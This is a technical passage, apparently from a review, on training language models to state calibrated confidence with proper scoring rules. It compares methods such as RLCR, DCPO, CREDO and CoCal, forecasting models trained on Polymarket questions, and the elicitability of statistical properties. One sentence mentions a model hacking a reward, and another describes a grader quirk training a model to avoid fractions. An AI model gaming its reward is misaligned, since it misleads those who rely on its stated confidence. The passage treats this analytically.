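On the Llama model, this improvement is about as large as any from reinforcement learning. The Qwen result is much weaker even on HotpotQA, so success on one model doesn't guarantee success on another. Li and colleagues also retrained the models with SaySelf, a 2024 method that bases its confidence targets on agreement among repeated answers. After that training, Llama had an ECE of 0.34 on HotpotQA.

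### Thresholds, stated confidence and the critic

Wu and colleagues compared three ways of training Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, on mathematics problems to teach it when to abstain. The first put a threshold in the prompt, which the model largely ignored. It refused too often when the threshold was zero and wrong answers carried no penalty, so it tended to be less accurate than a model given ordinary training. With a threshold of 1, it still gave some wrong answers. Wu and colleagues attribute these results to the noise from drawing a new threshold for every question.

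Having the model state a confidence worked much better, as did a method that needs no scoring-rule reward. PPO uses a second network, the *critic*, to predict the reward a response will earn. With the correctness reward, this prediction estimates the probability of success, and the critic learns it by minimizing the Brier loss. Wu and colleagues used the critic's prediction at the last token of each response as the confidence.

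The experiments tested these methods on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, and on the factual questions in SimpleQA. The table reports a smoothed version of expected calibration error (ECE) that does not depend on bins.

| Source of the confidence | BeyondAIME: smoothed ECE | AUROC | SimpleQA: smoothed ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before this training | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
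| Correctness + Brier reward | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Critic, correctness reward only | 0.06 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5, no extra training | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.84 |

On BeyondAIME, the critic was clearly the best calibrated. Its lead was not consistent even within mathematics. It had lower error than stated confidence on the 2025 AIME, an American competition, but higher error on the 2024 one. Accuracy on BeyondAIME was 39.5% with stated confidence, 38.7% with the critic, and 36.1% in a separate PPO run on the correctness reward. With 100 problems, these accuracy differences are too small to mean much.

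On SimpleQA, the critic was much worse calibrated than stated confidence, though it ranked answers slightly better. Like the classifiers and probes in the other studies, it learned the training task well but transferred poorly to other tasks. Users also benefit from the critic only if it runs alongside the model, and GRPO does not train one.

Wu and colleagues' training reduced their small model's extreme overconfidence on SimpleQA but did not come close to removing it. The model answered only 5.8% of the questions correctly, and its smoothed ECE of 0.46 suggests that its average confidence was around 50%. Its Brier loss was 0.34, worse than the 0.25 for always writing "50%". These results support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusions that calibration is a transferable skill and that the model rivals much larger ones on SimpleQA.

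Their claim to surpass GPT-5 on BeyondAIME also depends on the measure. They measured how much the ratio of right to wrong answers improves when users reject answers with confidence below a threshold, averaged over all thresholds. Their models improved this ratio far more than GPT-5 did. But GPT-5 had a slightly lower smoothed ECE than the model trained with the Brier reward, and it solved 68% of the problems.

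The model also attached a confidence to each step of its final solution, although the training data had grades only for the final answer. One version multiplied the steps' confidences and applied the combined reward to the product. This can hide overconfidence in the steps, because ten steps at 80% multiply to about 11%, a sensible confidence for a solution that is probably wrong. Another version used the lowest step's confidence instead, so the model could express low confidence in the solution only by giving at least one step a low confidence. With GPT-5 judging each step, smoothed ECE for the steps was 0.46 before training, 0.31 after training with the product, and 0.26 after training with the minimum.

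### Using confidence to choose among answers

If a model answers the same question several times, its confidences can help choose the final answer. Suppose three of five attempts give answer A with 30% confidence each, and two give answer B with 60% each. Majority voting picks A, but *confidence-weighted voting* adds up the confidences and picks B, by 1.2 to 0.9. Damani and colleagues tested this method with the RLCR model on seven sets of questions. On average, it was more accurate than majority voting, taking the single most confident answer, or weighting votes by the probability the model assigned to the text. Wu and colleagues also found that their model's confidence helped improve on majority voting.

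Wu and colleagues give an example showing that calibration doesn't guarantee such a gain. A model answers one question twice, gets it right once, and gives both answers 50% confidence. It answers another question three times, gets it right once, and gives each answer a confidence of one third. The model is perfectly calibrated, and its confidence is lower on the harder question, but that doesn't help in choosing among the answers to either question. Confidence can improve voting only if it differs between right and wrong answers to the same question.

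The RLCR model's confidences were also fairly consistent with each other. Since only one answer to a question can be right, the confidences in different answers to the same question should not add up to more than 1. Their sum was about 1 on HotpotQA but often exceeded 1 on unfamiliar questions, though by less than the correctness-only model's did. Averaging the confidences from several analyses the model wrote of the same answer lowered the Brier loss only modestly, because the analyses usually led to similar confidences.

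### Forecasting real events

When a question is about the future, nobody has the answer during training, and even an excellent forecaster remains unsure. The model only states the probability of an event it can't influence, so it can't hack the plain Brier reward in the way described earlier.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, used this reward to train a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The training data were 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet real money on events, along with news headlines published before each forecast. A second experiment added 100,000 questions generated by software from Lightning Rod Labs, where three of the researchers work. The model saw the questions in date order and only once each, because on a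 second pass it could remember the outcomes.

They tested the models on 1,265 later questions, counting a missing forecast as a Brier loss of 0.25:

| Forecaster | Brier loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 14B model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Trained with GRPO, without dividing by the standard deviation | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| Trained with ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
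| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

ReMax is another reinforcement-learning algorithm that does not divide rewards by their standard deviation. Training improved both accuracy and calibration, but the market still performed much better. The ReMax model's advantage over o1, a model from 2024, was barely significant, and the other model's was not significant. Part of the advantage may come from combining seven forecasts.

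The training algorithm strongly affected the forecasts, even though the reward was the same. With standard GRPO, 39% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, many of them exactly 0 or 1. Without the division by the standard deviation, only 8% were that extreme. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that such extreme forecasts probably mean the model is no longer searching and reasoning properly, and suggests stopping training early as one remedy.

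Turtel and colleagues also simulated bets against the market. The ReMax model made a profit of $52 on bets costing $433, while o1 made $39. Nearly all of the ReMax model's gains came from questions where the market price was between 40% and 60%. This suggests its forecasts contained some information the price did not reflect. But every model made a profit, including the one without the new training, so the simulation may have been too generous, for example by allowing only one cent per trade for costs.

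In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) had the model look for its own evidence. They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which uses 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time, on an environment built from more than 2,100 Polymarket questions. The model could search the web, read pages and look up financial data, with filters to block anything published after the forecast date. Under a Brier reward, calibration improved by 30–40% and the average number of searches per forecast fell from 3.8 to 2.25.

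Afifi and colleagues, at the company Future Principle, report that the trained model beat four frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.5. Its Brier loss was 0.254. If they scored forecasts as Turtel and colleagues did, always answering "50%" would have given a slightly lower loss of 0.25, so beating the other models on these questions did not require good forecasts.

### Small models and few replications

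RLCR's effect on calibration has the best independent support, because Lee and Lee replicated it on three models. They also tested a version of Wu and colleagues' method that combines the confidences of separate steps. On Qwen3-8B, it lowered ECE from 0.32 to 0.17 on mathematics and from 0.48 to 0.31 on unfamiliar questions, a smaller improvement than RLCR's. Damani and colleagues, Lee and Lee, and Li and colleagues did not compare their own methods with Rewarding Doubt.

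These rewards outperform separate predictors mostly in transfer to unfamiliar questions. On familiar questions, a classifier, probe or critic often does as well or better. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, calls for comparisons between scoring-rule training and an external calibrator with the same data, model and computing budget. RLCR transferred better than Damani and colleagues' classifiers, even though the classifiers had the same base model and used more computation in total.

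All the trained models except Afifi and colleagues' had between 3 and 14 billion parameters. Bani-Harouni and colleagues expect similar results on larger models but lacked the resources to test them. But larger models may start out better calibrated and so have less to gain. In Wu and colleagues' tests on BeyondAIME, GPT-5 and o4-mini were more often right when they stated higher confidence, which was not true of most of the other frontier models. These results don't show whether OpenAI trained either model with a scoring-rule reward.

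Wu and colleagues' study has the closest connection to a large developer, because most of the researchers were at ByteDance Seed, the AI research group of TikTok's parent company. But their experiment used a small open model from another company, not a ByteDance product.

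## Why can training leave a model miscalibrated under a proper reward?

A strictly proper reward is highest, on average, when the model states its true probability of success. Training may not reach this optimum because the algorithm distorts the reward, the model almost never samples the right number, or training stops too early. Training can also reach the optimum without producing the probability the user wants, because the reward compares the confidence with something other than whether this answer is right.

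### Dividing by the standard deviation

In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) show that dividing by the group's standard deviation, the last step in GRPO's advantage calculation, causes overconfidence when all the rollouts in a group predict the same uncertain event.

Suppose the event has a 70% chance of happening, and half the rollouts in a group state 70% while the other half state 90%. Here is the advantage that a rollout stating 90% receives under the Brier reward:

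| Calculation | Event happens | Event doesn't happen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the mean | +0.04 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
| Subtract the mean, then divide | +1 | −1 | +0.40 |

Without the division, the overconfident forecast loses on average, because its rare losses are four times as large as its frequent gains. The division makes the gains and losses equal in size, so the forecast that wins more often does better on average.

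The same thing happens under any smooth proper rule once the stated confidences are close together. Near a confidence q, the Brier reward for going slightly higher is proportional to 1 − q if the event happens, and the penalty is proportional to q if it doesn't. These factors make honesty optimal. But the spread of rewards within the group is proportional to the same factors, so dividing by the spread cancels them. The remaining push is +1 if the event happens and −1 if it doesn't, which averages 2p − 1 for an event with probability p. This is the slope of the expected absolute-error reward, and that reward is highest at a confidence of 0% or 100%.

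Subtracting the mean does not cause this bias. Bereket and Leskovec prove that, without the division, the expected advantage is the true one multiplied by (G − 1)/G, where G is the group size. That factor changes the size of the updates but not their direction. They also show that the bias from the division starts small when the model's forecasts are spread evenly over all values, and grows as they concentrate on one side of 50%. The bias toward overconfidence therefore gets stronger as the model becomes more overconfident.

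The first experiment used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own hidden probability of "yes". The "model" was a table of probabilities for writing each number from 0.01 to 0.99, so a lack of capacity couldn't explain any failure. With a logarithmic reward, standard GRPO ended up predicting 0.01 for every category with a hidden probability below one half and 0.99 for every category above it. The second experiment used results from real cells to train Qwen3-4B to predict whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in other genes.

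| Algorithm | Artificial questions: ECE | AUROC | Gene experiments: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

Accuracy, counting a forecast above 50% as "yes", was almost the same for all three, so it did not reveal the problem. The average reward on held-out gene experiments did, because it began to fall early in training under standard GRPO. Bereket and Leskovec calculated a similar bias for the Brier reward but did not train a model with it. Turtel and colleagues' forecasting experiments, described earlier, partly fill that gap because they used the Brier reward and got far fewer extreme forecasts after removing the division.

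The bias is probably weaker when each rollout gives its own answer, as in RLCR. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, dividing by the standard deviation scales all the rewards equally, so it can't enlarge the gains of the right answers relative to the losses of the wrong ones. But when every answer is right, only the confidences differ, and the division turns small differences between them into full-sized advantages for the highest confidences. With p = 0.7 and eight independent rollouts, about 6% of groups are all right and almost none are all wrong, so training still pushes confidence up somewhat. Leaving out the division, as Finlay and colleagues do in CALIBER, is a simple precaution.

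### Confidences that the model rarely writes

Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model samples. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, use *confidence prior* to mean the distribution of confidences a model states before this training. They sampled ten responses to each problem in a mathematics set from three open models, Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. All three almost always stated one of a few high values, whether the answer was right or wrong, and stated a confidence below 50% in under 5% of responses.

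Suppose an answer has p = 0.4, and the model writes "95%" in 99% of samples and "40%" in the other 1%. Honesty earns −0.24 on average under the Brier reward, against about −0.54 for "95%". But the expected update to a value's score (the number that the model converts into a probability) is

probability of writing the value × (its average reward − the model's average reward).

For "40%" this is 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.003. If the model wrote each value half the time, it would be 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.076, about 25 times as large. In 92% of groups of eight rollouts, "40%" never appears, so those groups provide no evidence that it would receive a higher reward.

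A model that always writes the same number for a given answer has difficulty moving away from that number when it is wrong. The consistency is not itself a fault, since reporting a single honest number earns the most reward. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not improve, and it kept using few distinct values for each question. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower. The model had learned to lower its confidence overall without learning much about which questions called for lower confidence.

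Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised training before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and replace the confidence in each with a target halfway between the question's success rate and the response's grade. About 61% of these targets are exactly 0 or 1, so the researchers select equal numbers of responses for each target value. The model learns the new confidences from both right and wrong responses, but it learns reasoning only from the right ones.

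| Training | Mathematics: ECE | AUROC | Other questions: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalibSFT only | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| RLCR only | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

Accuracy also rose by nearly two points when CalibSFT came before RLCR. ECE fell for all five reinforcement-learning methods tested, on both kinds of question. These results support the explanation based on rare values but don't isolate it, because CalibSFT teaches the model better confidences as well as more varied ones.

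### One reward for the answer and its confidence

In basic GRPO, every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. Suppose a model gives a correct answer and states 55% confidence when 80% would be calibrated. Its reward under RLCR is about 0.80, well above the reward for any wrong answer in the group, so the update makes "55%" more likely along with the reasoning that led to the answer. This effect averages out over many rollouts because the answer's grade is already fixed when the model writes its confidence, but it adds noise.

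Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that the problem goes beyond noise. They prove that if a model is overconfident and its more confident rollouts are more often right, the update that most directly improves accuracy and the one that most directly improves calibration point in partly opposite directions. Suppose half of a model's rollouts on a question state 90% confidence and are right 70% of the time, while the other half state 70% and are right 30% of the time. Mean confidence is 80% and accuracy is 50%. Producing more of the second kind of rollout would lower mean confidence, but it would also lower accuracy.

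But the proof assumes that the accuracy confidence must match is fixed. If the model in the example switched entirely to the second kind of rollout, its confidence would fall to 70% and its accuracy to 30%, so its overconfidence would grow from 30 to 40 points. The theorem also concerns average confidence on a question, whereas RLCR scores each rollout separately. The Brier part of RLCR's reward favors wrong answers only at confidences below 50%. The theorem therefore doesn't establish a conflict in RLCR, and the case for separate updates rests mainly on experiments.

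Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO (Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization), computes two advantages for each rollout: one for correctness, which updates only the reasoning and answer, and one for calibration, which updates only the confidence. In their tests on five sets of mathematics problems, removing this separation lowered accuracy from 60.8% to 57.3% and raised ECE from 0.13 to 0.26. The lack of separation can't be the whole reason for the higher ECE, since RLCR also uses one reward for the reasoning, answer and confidence, and had an ECE of 0.14 on the same problems.

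Three other studies have compared the two methods: one by Wang and colleagues, *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) and *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2026). All four studies trained Qwen3-8B on DeepScaleR, a collection of mathematics problems, but their test sets differ. Each cell lists results for models asked to state a confidence, in the order correctness reward, RLCR, DCPO.

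| Study | Accuracy on mathematics (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 57.4 / 56.5 / 60.8 | 0.37 / 0.14 / 0.13 |
| Wang and colleagues | 64.2 / 65.3 / 64.7 | 0.32 / 0.14 / 0.12 |
| Fan and colleagues | 70.6 / 68.2 / 72.2 | 0.20 / 0.16 / 0.22 |
| Ni and colleagues | 60.2 / 53.9 / 58.8 | 0.34 / 0.11 / 0.14 |

DCPO was four to five points more accurate than RLCR in three of the studies and slightly less accurate in the fourth. Its ECE was lower in two and higher in two. Separate updates therefore seem to protect accuracy fairly reliably, while their effect on calibration is unclear. (The methods also differ in other ways, including the target for the confidence.)

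Ni and colleagues report larger losses of accuracy, 9.9 points for RLCR and 5.0 for DCPO, compared with a correctness-trained model that did not have to state a confidence and scored 63.8%. Merely asking that model for a confidence lowered its accuracy to 60.2%, so part of the reported loss comes from the request.

They also found that RLCR's confidences were highly polarized, with more than 99% falling in the lowest or highest bin on one set of competition problems. Dividing by the standard deviation could produce this pattern, but they did not test that explanation.

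### Confidence without sampled digits

Another approach is to stop having the model write its confidence as text during training. Sampling the digits can raise the expected Brier loss. If a model should state 70% but writes 60% half the time and 80% the other half, its expected loss is higher by 0.01, the variance of what it writes. Sampling also prevents the training algorithm from calculating how a small change in the number would affect the loss, so it has to try different numbers and compare their rewards.

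Fan and colleagues' method, CREDO, reserves two tokens that have no other use, here called H and L. At the place where the confidence belongs, it takes

c = P(H) / (P(H) + P(L))

as the model's confidence. No sampling is involved, so ordinary calculus gives the effect of every model parameter on the squared error, and training can move c directly toward its target. It doesn't have to wait for the model to write a rare number. (The updates do shrink when c is near 0 or 1.) Reinforcement learning still trains the reasoning and the answer.

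In a single run on mathematics, CREDO had 75.3% accuracy and an ECE of 0.09, both better than any of the three-run averages in Fan and colleagues' row of the table. Its accuracy advantage comes largely from a separate feature that gives more weight to rollouts whose outcome differs most from the stated confidence. Without that feature, its accuracy was 72.1%, about the same as DCPO's.

Fan and colleagues also tested whether sampling noise alone explains the other methods' errors. They replaced the number each trained model wrote with the average over the digits it might have written. AUROC improved for every method, but RLCR's ECE stayed at 0.16 and DCPO's fell only from 0.22 to 0.19. Sampling noise therefore made the written numbers worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, but most of the miscalibration was already in the probabilities the models gave to the digits.

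CoCal, the method of Ni and colleagues, trains a small second network to predict each grade from the language model's internal activations, while the language model itself trains only on the correctness reward. The second network learns from rollouts throughout training, including the early ones, when mistakes are more common. On mathematics, CoCal had an ECE of 0.10 and an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.11 and 0.86 for RLCR. A network of the same design trained only on the finished model's answers had an ECE of 0.12.

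The difference was much larger on factual questions, which neither network had trained on. One version of CoCal had an ECE of 0.10 there, compared with 0.18 for the network trained afterwards, 0.35 for RLCR and 0.48 for DCPO. In the earlier experiments, separate predictors usually transferred worse than rewarded confidence, so this result suggests that a predictor's training data may matter as much as whether it is separate from the model. But CoCal does not calibrate the confidence that the model itself writes, and it needs access to the model's activations.

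### The chance for this answer or for this question

The reward also needs a target to compare the confidence with, such as the rollout's own grade or the share of right answers in its group. A reward based on the group's share is no longer strictly per-sample, because it depends on other rollouts' grades. Finlay and colleagues argue that the choice of target should depend on when the model states its confidence.

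In the earlier example of a model that checks its work, the honest confidence is 60% before the model starts and 90% or 30% after the check, depending on the result.

For a confidence stated before the reasoning, both targets average 60%, so the Brier loss is lowest at 60% with either. The group's share is less noisy, since the average of eight independent grades has a variance of 0.03, compared with 0.24 for a single grade. For a confidence stated after the check, a model trained to match the group's share should still state about 60% regardless of the check's result, whereas one trained on each rollout's own grade should state 90% or 30%.

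Some methods mix the two. Fan and colleagues derive the best report for a squared-error loss when the target gives weight γ to the rollout's grade and 1 − γ to the share in a group of G:

best report = λ × (chance that this answer is right) + (1 − λ) × (chance of solving the question), with λ = γ + (1 − γ)/G.

With equal weights and eight rollouts, λ is about 0.56. In the example, the optimal confidence is then 77% for answers that are right 90% of the time and 43% for answers that are right 30% of the time. The model is underconfident about its good attempts and overconfident about its poor ones, even though its average confidence is correct. Wang and colleagues prove that their mixed target preserves the optimum for the question as a whole under any proper rule. The result holds for individual answers only if the model can't distinguish good attempts from poor ones.

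Researchers accept this distortion to reduce noise. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, using only the rollout's own grade reduced accuracy from 60.8% to 58.7% and left ECE nearly unchanged, while using only the group's share raised ECE from 0.13 to 0.21. Fan and colleagues got the best accuracy and Brier loss by weighting the two equally, although the rollout's grade alone gave a lower ECE on programming problems.

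DCPO adds a second distortion because its confidence reward uses the absolute difference from the mixed target, which Tan and colleagues point out is not a proper rule. Suppose the model solves a question 70% of the time and can't tell which attempts are right. With equal weights and a large group, the target is 0.85 for a right answer and 0.35 for a wrong one. Average absolute error is lowest at the more common target, so the model's best report is 85%.

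The version of CoCal that did so well on factual questions also has a biased target. For a right answer, the target is the share of the group's attempts that were right, and for a wrong answer it is zero. When every attempt has a 70% chance of being right, the best prediction is 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%. As with RL-ARC, this underconfidence may have helped on unfamiliar questions, where models tend to be overconfident.

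CALIBER avoids mixing targets by asking for two confidences. The target is the group's share for the confidence given before the reasoning, and the rollout's own grade for the one given after the answer. On a set of mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way had an ECE 52.5% lower than the same model trained with the best single-confidence method, and its accuracy was within 2.1 points of the highest. Matching each confidence to its own target helped most on unfamiliar questions. Finlay and colleagues had to train the first confidence alone before adding the other rewards, because using all the rewards from the start made optimization difficult.

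### Stopping short of the optimum

No model reaches the true optimum, because that would require using all the available information perfectly. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) finds that it is enough for calibration if no simple relabeling of the model's own confidences would lower the loss by much.

Suppose a model states 90% confidence on a quarter of its answers and is right on 70% of those. Relabeling them "70%" would lower the average Brier loss by 0.25 × 0.2² = 0.01. Relabeling can lower the loss by at most the calibration term in Murphy's decomposition. ECE is at most the square root of that term, so if the term is at most 0.01, ECE is at most 0.1.

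Błasiok and colleagues consider only relabelings that change gradually with the stated confidence, and they bound a smoothed measure of calibration error instead of ECE. They also prove the converse, that such relabeling can improve a nearly calibrated model only slightly. They prove similar results for other proper losses, including log loss.

This condition is much weaker than honesty about each answer. A model that can't tell hard questions from easy ones meets it by stating its overall accuracy, because no relabeling would help. An ordinary classifier can often make the necessary correction by adjusting its last layer. A language model that writes its confidence has to shift probability from one number to another, and a narrow confidence prior and division by the standard deviation both obstruct that shift. The guarantee also covers only the kind of questions on which the loss is low,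 not unfamiliar ones.

When some error remains, the choice of proper rule affects whether the model tends to overstate or understate p. Among the users with different thresholds described earlier, overstating p misleads only those with thresholds just above p, so a rule that gives more weight to high thresholds penalizes overstatement more than understatement.

Tan and colleagues arrange several safe rewards along a spectrum on this basis. For an answer with p = 0.7, here is how much expected reward the model loses by being off by 20 points in either direction:

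| Reward | Stating 90% | Stating 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Tilted toward overconfidence | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| Correctness + Brier | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Tilted toward underconfidence | 0.081 | 0.049 |
| q if right, q + ln(1 − q) if wrong | 0.130 | 0.047 |

The first and third rows come from two adjustable families, each with its parameter set to 4. Raising the first family's parameter further brings it closer to the correctness reward, which does not penalize overstatement. The logarithmic score does not fit on this spectrum because it penalizes overstatement more when p is above one half and understatement more when p is below it. It therefore favors errors toward 50%.

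A tilted rule biases a model's stated confidence when the model can't control that number precisely. Suppose the number is always 10 points above or below the value the model has learned to center on, with equal probability. For p = 0.7, the best center is 70% under the Brier score but about 67% under the rule in the last row. Missing information alone doesn't cause this bias. If a model can't tell apart answers with different chances of being right, the average of those chances is still the best report under every strictly proper rule.

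In Tan and colleagues' experiments, models trained with these rewards tended to err in the predicted direction relative to one another. A rule that favors underconfidence may therefore still leave an initially overconfident model overconfident, though less so. Such a rule may be a reasonable choice where confident errors are especially harmful.

### When the grader is wrong

Every reward so far depends on the grader's mark, which can be wrong. For example, a program that compares answers with a reference may reject "0.5" when the reference is "1/2". Suppose a grader rejects a random 10% of right answers and never accepts a wrong one. If an answer has probability c of being right, the grader marks it correct with probability 0.9c, so stating 0.9c maximizes the expected value of a strictly proper reward. The best report is therefore 90% for an answer that is certain to be right and 72% for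 one with an 80% chance of being right.

A developer who measures ECE with the same grader will find no error, because the grader marks 72% of the answers labeled "72%" as correct. Measured against the true answers, however, the model is underconfident. More training can't fix this because the model has already reached the reward's optimum.

False acceptances raise low confidences in the same way. If the grader rejects 10% of right answers and also accepts 5% of wrong ones, the best report for an answer with probability c of being right is 0.05 + 0.85c. The model then overstates its confidence in answers with less than a one-in-three chance of being right, and understates it in answers more likely to be right than that.

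If both error rates are known and constant, the developer can recover c by subtracting 0.05 from the stated confidence and dividing by 0.85. Real graders rarely have constant error rates. A grader that rejects most fractions but accepts decimals trains the model to give low confidence to right answers written as fractions, and the correctness reward trains it to avoid writing fractions. No single correction works for both formats, so the developer needs a sample of hand-checked answers in both.

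## Which other properties of a distribution can be rewarded from one outcome?

A stated confidence is one number about a yes-or-no outcome. Users also ask models how long a delivery will take, what a repair will cost or how much a result could vary. The answer describes a distribution that the model doesn't control, and usually only one outcome from it is available in training. A score based on that outcome can reward an honest report of the mean or median, but no such score can reward an honest report of the variance.

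Suppose a parcel takes 1, 2, 3 or 10 days, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The mean delivery time is 2.6 days, the median is 2 and the most likely time is 1. All three are honest answers to someone who asks how long the parcel will take. The score used in training determines which one a model learns to give.

A *property* is any number, or list of numbers, that can be calculated from a distribution. It is *elicitable* if some loss, computed from the model's report r and the outcome y, has its lowest expected value exactly when r is the property's true value. The same loss has to work for every distribution under consideration, since nobody running the training knows the true one. Elicitability extends strictly proper scoring from probabilities to other numbers. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, traces the concept to work by Osband in 1985.

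### Properties that one outcome can reward

The mean is elicitable through squared error. The expected loss from reporting r is (r − mean)² plus the variance, so it is smallest when r is the mean. The same reasoning applies to the Brier loss, which is squared error for an outcome that is always 0 or 1. For the parcel, the expected loss is 6.64 for stating 2.6 days and 7.00 for stating 2 days.

Absolute error, |r − y|, elicits the median. A small increase in r raises the error if the parcel arrives before r and lowers it by the same amount if the parcel arrives after r, so expected error is lowest when half the probability is on each side of r. Absolute error therefore fails as a score for confidence. The grade of an answer with p = 0.7 is more likely to be 1 than 0, so its median is 1, and a model that states 100% is reporting that median correctly.

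If underestimates and overestimates are penalized differently, the best report is a different *quantile*, the value that the outcome stays at or below with a given probability. The *pinball loss* for probability α gives a penalty of α for each day the report is too low and 1 − α for each day it is too high. With α = 0.8, the penalty per day is four times as large for a report that is too low, and the best report for the parcel is 3 days, because the parcel arrives within 3 days with probability 0.9 and within any shorter time with probability at most 0.7. If α were exactly 0.9, every report from 3 to 10 days would do equally well, so the score has a single best report only when the quantile is unique.

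Gneiting uses a simulation to show that a constant forecast can beat a well-informed one when the score doesn't match the question. Three forecasters predict the value of a volatile asset 100,000 times. A statistician knows the process that generates the values and always states the true mean, an optimist always says 5, and a pessimist always says 0.05. Under squared error the statistician wins, with a loss of 5.07 against 22.73 for the optimist and 7.61 for the pessimist. Under absolute error the pessimist beats her, 0.96 to 0.97, because the asset's median is less than half of its mean. When the error is measured as a fraction of the forecast, the optimist wins. A forecaster who has the statistician's knowledge and tailors each report to the score beats all three under both absolute error and this relative error.

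Ratios of averages are elicitable too. Suppose a courier spends $100 every day, delivering 10 parcels on half of the days and 50 on the rest. The average daily cost divided by the average number of parcels is $100/30, or $3.33 per parcel. Squared error on each day's cost per parcel would elicit the average of $10 and $2, which is $6. Multiplying each day's squared error by that day's number of parcels elicits $3.33. Brehmer (2017), in *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management*, proves the general result for ratios with a positive denominator.

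Weighting a score can also accidentally change which property it rewards. A developer who cares about percentage errors might divide the squared error by y². This changes the best report for the parcel from 2.6 days to about 1.26, by a formula that Gneiting discusses.

A model can also report the whole distribution. The logarithmic score works as before, using the probability the model gave to the outcome. For numerical outcomes, Waghmare and Ziegel describe an alternative called the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS), which is the most popular one in meteorology. It adds up the Brier losses for the events "the parcel arrives within x days" over all x. If the model reports the true distribution and the parcel arrives on day 2, the loss is 0.4² for the day from 1 to 2, 0.3² for the day from 2 to 3, and 0.1² for each of the seven days from 3 to 10, for a total of 0.32.

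Anyone who has the whole distribution can calculate every other property from it. But specifying a distribution over n possible outcomes takes n − 1 numbers, which is impractical if the outcome is, say, a paragraph of text.

With a finite set of candidate answers, the correctness reward also elicits the mode, which is the most likely answer. The average reward is the probability that the reported answer is right, so reporting the most likely answer maximizes it. If two answers tie for most likely, both are optimal.

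A proof in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) implies that such ties occur for any property with finitely many values. As the odds shift gradually from favoring answer A to favoring answer B, the expected rewards for the two answers also change gradually, so at some point they are equal. The definition of "elicitable" therefore has to allow several correct values at once for these properties.

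### Why one outcome cannot reward an honest variance

The variance measures how far outcomes typically fall from their mean, and a single outcome shows no spread, which suggests that the variance cannot be rewarded from one outcome. A condition due to Osband gives a proof. If two distributions have the same value of an elicitable property, every mixture of them must have that value too. A mixture draws from one with probability λ and from the other with probability 1 − λ.

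To prove this, suppose that some loss elicits the property and that both distributions have the value t. The expected loss of a report r under the mixture is

λ × (expected loss of r under one) + (1 − λ) × (expected loss of r under the other).

Each term is lowest at r = t and higher everywhere else, so the sum is too. The mixture's value must therefore be t.

No loss on one outcome elicits the variance. A quantity that is always 0 has a variance of 0, and so does a quantity that is always 1. To elicit the variance, a loss would therefore have to score a report of 0 better than a report of 1/4, both when the outcome is 0 and when it is 1. But the even mixture of these two quantities is a fair coin with sides 0 and 1, which has a variance of 1/4. A model forecasting the coin would always score better by reporting a variance of 0.

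The width of a forecast interval can't be rewarded from one outcome either, for the same reason. An interval that leaves out 10% of the probability at each end has width 0 for both constants and width 1 for the coin.

The proof needs distributions with different means. If everyone knows that the mean delivery time is 2.6 days, the loss (r − (y − 2.6)²)² elicits the variance, because the variance is then the mean of (y − 2.6)².

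### Reporting more than one number

If nobody knows the mean, the model can report it as well. Let m be the reported mean and s the reported mean of y². The loss

(m − y)² + (s − y²)²

elicits both, and the variance is s − m². For the parcel, the honest reports are 2.6 and 13.4, which give 13.4 − 2.6² = 6.64. The model could also state the variance v directly, with v + m² taking the place of s in the loss. The pair of mean and variance is therefore elicitable even though the variance alone is not. The two constants no longer cause trouble because their means differ.

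Adding separate losses works whenever each number is elicitable by itself, and *Constructing elicitable risk measures* (2025) also uses this approach. For example, a model can report a forecast interval by stating its two ends and receiving a pinball loss for each.

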